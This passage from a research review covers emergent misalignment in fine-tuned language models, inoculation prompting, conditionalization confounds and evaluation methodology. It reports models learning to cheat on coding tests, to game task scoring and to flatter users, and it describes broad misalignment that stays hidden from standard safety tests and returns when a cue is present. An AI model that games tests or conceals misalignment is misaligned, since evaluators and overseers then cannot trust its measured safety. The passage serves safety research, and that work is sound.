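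Gemma-4-31B also learned very little of the two trained behaviours, but training on the thirteen datasets had some effect, since its deception score shifted by 0.425. These checks of learning are rough, with only 23 questions for hallucination, 71 for sycophancy and one training run per dataset. All the models also had the same learning rate, which may have been too low for some. Among the other six models, those that learned more of the trained behaviour didn't reliably become more misaligned elsewhere. For example, Qwen3-32B learned nearly twice as much hallucination as Gemma-3-12B, but its overall shift was slightly smaller.

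Ministral-3-14B had both the largest shift and the largest loss of capability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be lost ability. Gemma-3-4B lost almost as much capability with a much smaller shift, so lost ability can't be the whole explanation. Ministral also shifted by 0.275 in the control, after training on secure code, while no other control exceeded 0.09. Fine-tuning on any kind of code may have disturbed this model, in which case its result for insecure code is weaker evidence about the effect of the insecurity.

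The capability scores can also mislead, because a model that has learned to give wrong answers would get the same score as one that no longer knows the right ones. Training on wrong legal advice lowered scores on the science questions by an average of 10.6 points across the models, and either change could explain the drop.

Even using two judges doesn't guarantee a correct result. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the judges' agreement was 0.80 with each other but only about 0.6 with a human annotator. These figures come from different sets of replies, but they suggest that the judges may share some mistakes.

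Finally, a short test can miss the damage. Most research on emergent misalignment uses the same eight open-ended questions or an extended set of 56. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code gave a misalignment rate of zero on the eight questions but shifted discrimination on EMERGE by 0.18. A defence that brings the score on the eight questions to zero may therefore leave other bad behaviour in place.

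### How inoculation prompting works

Some protective methods change the prompts a model sees in training, which creates another way to misread its scores. The best-studied method is inoculation prompting. Two teams found that they were testing the same idea, and in October 2025 each published a paper with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. One is by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, and the other is by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues.

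As in Kaczér and colleagues' version, the training prompts temporarily include an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, while the answers stay unchanged. Tan and colleagues demonstrated the method with school maths answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

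Both teams explain this by saying that the instruction leaves the model less to learn. With the instruction, the model already tends to write Spanish, so the Spanish in the training answers produces little error and changes the model little. This fits Huang and colleagues' theory, in which prediction error drives both learning and the loss of safety. Wichers and colleagues also found that the more strongly an instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour before training, the better it tended to suppress that behaviour afterwards. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of their five tests. The exception was a base model that didn't follow the instructions even before training.

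In one experiment with inoculation prompts, every training example was a program that cheated by passing only the test provided. With two of the four prompts, the trained model still wrote more correct programs than the starting model. It had apparently learned to follow instructions and write valid code without learning to cheat.

The method is sensitive to wording. When a model was learning to flatter users about their maths, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked as an inoculation, but "Respond as if the above solution is correct" worked much less well. Preliminary experiments also suggested that longer training can weaken the effect.

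### When a changed prompt hides what a model learned

A model trained with a fixed instruction but tested without it may behave like the starting model simply because the instruction is missing. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call this conditionalization, meaning that a behaviour appears much more strongly with a cue from training than without it.

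Changing the prompt between training and testing can make a model that learned look like one that didn't. In the invented medical example, method A raised accuracy only from 40% to 46%, a fifth of the gain from plain fine-tuning. Suppose method A had used the same opening sentence in every training prompt, and the model scored 70% once that sentence was restored. The model would then have learned the whole task, and the 46% would only show that it didn't use what it had learned when the sentence was missing. Its harmfulness rate might also have been low only because the sentence was missing.

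Riché and Warncke looked for this effect in seven set-ups based on the two teams' experiments, using mostly small Qwen models. Each set-up had a wanted trait to keep and an unwanted one to suppress. In three of them, the wanted trait was the narrow behaviour in the data, such as bad medical advice, and the unwanted one was its spread to other subjects. Besides ordinary inoculation prompts, they tried irrelevant ones, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise", and many rewordings of a single inoculation prompt. Rewording weakens the cue because the model can't rely on one fixed sentence.

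The table gives their own ratings of the evidence.

| Set-up | Irrelevant prompts suppress some traits | Fixed inoculation suppresses both traits | Rewording restores the wanted trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish and capitals | No | Strong | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
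| Cheating on how a task is scored | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Programs that pass only the shown test | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Persuasive but toxic replies | Moderate | Moderate | Inconclusive |

In the experiments on pairs of styles, a sentence unrelated to either style could partly or fully suppress some traits. Fixed inoculation prompts suppressed the wanted style along with the unwanted one. At best, using thousands of rewordings brought back most of the wanted style with only a small increase in the unwanted one. With Spanish and capital letters, rewording brought back both traits, and with insecure code, it entirely removed the protection against broad misalignment.

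Even a change between two ordinary system prompts (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) reduced measured misalignment. Riché and Warncke trained on insecure code with Qwen's default system prompt and tested with "You are a helpful assistant". They found much less emergent misalignment than when they used the same prompt for both. A protective method that happens to change the system prompt could therefore appear to reduce misalignment when the prompt change caused the reduction.

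Riché and Warncke also describe a case in which the model really doesn't learn. If the added instruction asks for exactly the behaviour in the training data, such as giving harmful medical advice, a model that follows it already gives nearly the same answers as the data, and training has almost nothing left to change. The instruction looks like a selective defence but blocks nearly all learning. They warn that one of the inoculation prompts in each of their three experiments on emergent misalignment may have worked this way.

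### Evidence that inoculation can be selective

Both teams that proposed inoculation tested whether any changed prompt would work. Wichers and colleagues tried four instructions unrelated to cheating, such as one asking the model to avoid the programming language C#, and these worked much worse than instructions to cheat. For insecure code, Tan and colleagues wrote a placebo that closely resembled an effective inoculation prompt but left out the statement that the code contained subtle errors. Neither this placebo nor a meaningless string of characters prevented emergent misalignment.

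The wanted behaviour also survived in several cases. Tan and colleagues found that when the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" was removed, models inoculated with it still showed the narrow behaviour they had been trained on, while broad misalignment fell sharply. If removing the instruction had hidden everything the models had learned, it would have hidden the narrow behaviour too. But inoculation wasn't always selective. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also weakened its habit of using capitals, though this didn't happen with Qwen.

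Riché and Warncke accept that when inoculation works well, it mainly affects the unwanted trait. They claim that conditionalization explains part of the published effect in at least some cases, but say they can't determine how large a part. Rewording the instruction doesn't settle this, because it may also weaken the inoculation, and a trait could return for either reason. On insecure code, their result conflicts with Tan and colleagues' placebo test, since one of their irrelevant prompts significantly reduced misalignment. Riché and Warncke used a weaker model and one random seed per result, so the conflict could come from the model, the prompt or chance.

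### Misalignment that returns with a cue

Conditionalization can also leave harmful behaviour in a model that passes the standard safety tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied three ways of reducing emergent misalignment: mixing harmless examples into the training data, training on harmless examples afterwards, and inoculation. All three greatly reduced misaligned answers to the usual questions, often to almost none. When the researchers changed the questions to resemble the training data, misaligned answers returned, including kinds of misbehaviour absent from that data. With inoculation, harmless instructions that resembled the training instruction sometimes also brought misaligned answers back.

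The defences still often lowered the rate of misalignment when the cue was present, and after enough later training on harmless data, the cue rarely brought it back. Inoculation also left less hidden misalignment in some models when the training answers came from the model itself or included its reasoning. But a low score on standard questions could come from a model that never learned the broad misalignment or from one that shows it only in certain contexts. The strongest defence in Kaczér and colleagues' comparison mixed in harmless data, so it is a natural candidate for testing with a cue present.

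### Checks for each problem

To deal with noise, researchers need to repeat the fine-tuning, not just the safety test. If the standard deviation is 3.9 points, as in the worst case above, five runs of each method would be enough to distinguish a difference of about six points from chance. Fraser and colleagues argue that five runs of one model can be more useful than single runs of five models. Researchers should also choose settings on one set of safety prompts and report results on another. If they used the same prompts for both, the safest of five equally good runs would look about 4.5 points safer than their average.

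To detect lost ability, a study can report each model's capability and how often it replies incoherently or refuses harmless requests, alongside its harmfulness rate. It can report these for the starting model as well as the fine-tuned ones. When the training data contain harmful examples, a matched control trained on good answers shows how much of the change comes from fine-tuning itself. Researchers should also test for the trained behaviour before calling a model resistant, as the two models at the bottom of the EMERGE table show.

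For methods that change the training prompts, researchers can test both learning and safety with and without the training prompt. If the task gain and the harmful behaviour both appear only with the prompt, the model has learned to make both conditional on it. If the gain is missing in both tests, the model probably didn't learn the task. The best evidence of selective protection is a task gain that remains without the prompt, with no harmful behaviour in either test. Researchers should also give the starting model any inoculation prompt used in training, because such a prompt openly asks for bad behaviour and even the starting model may comply. They should also try harmless prompts that share the style or subject of the training data. Training another copy with an irrelevant sentence in place of the inoculation prompt would show how much of the effect any changed prompt can produce.
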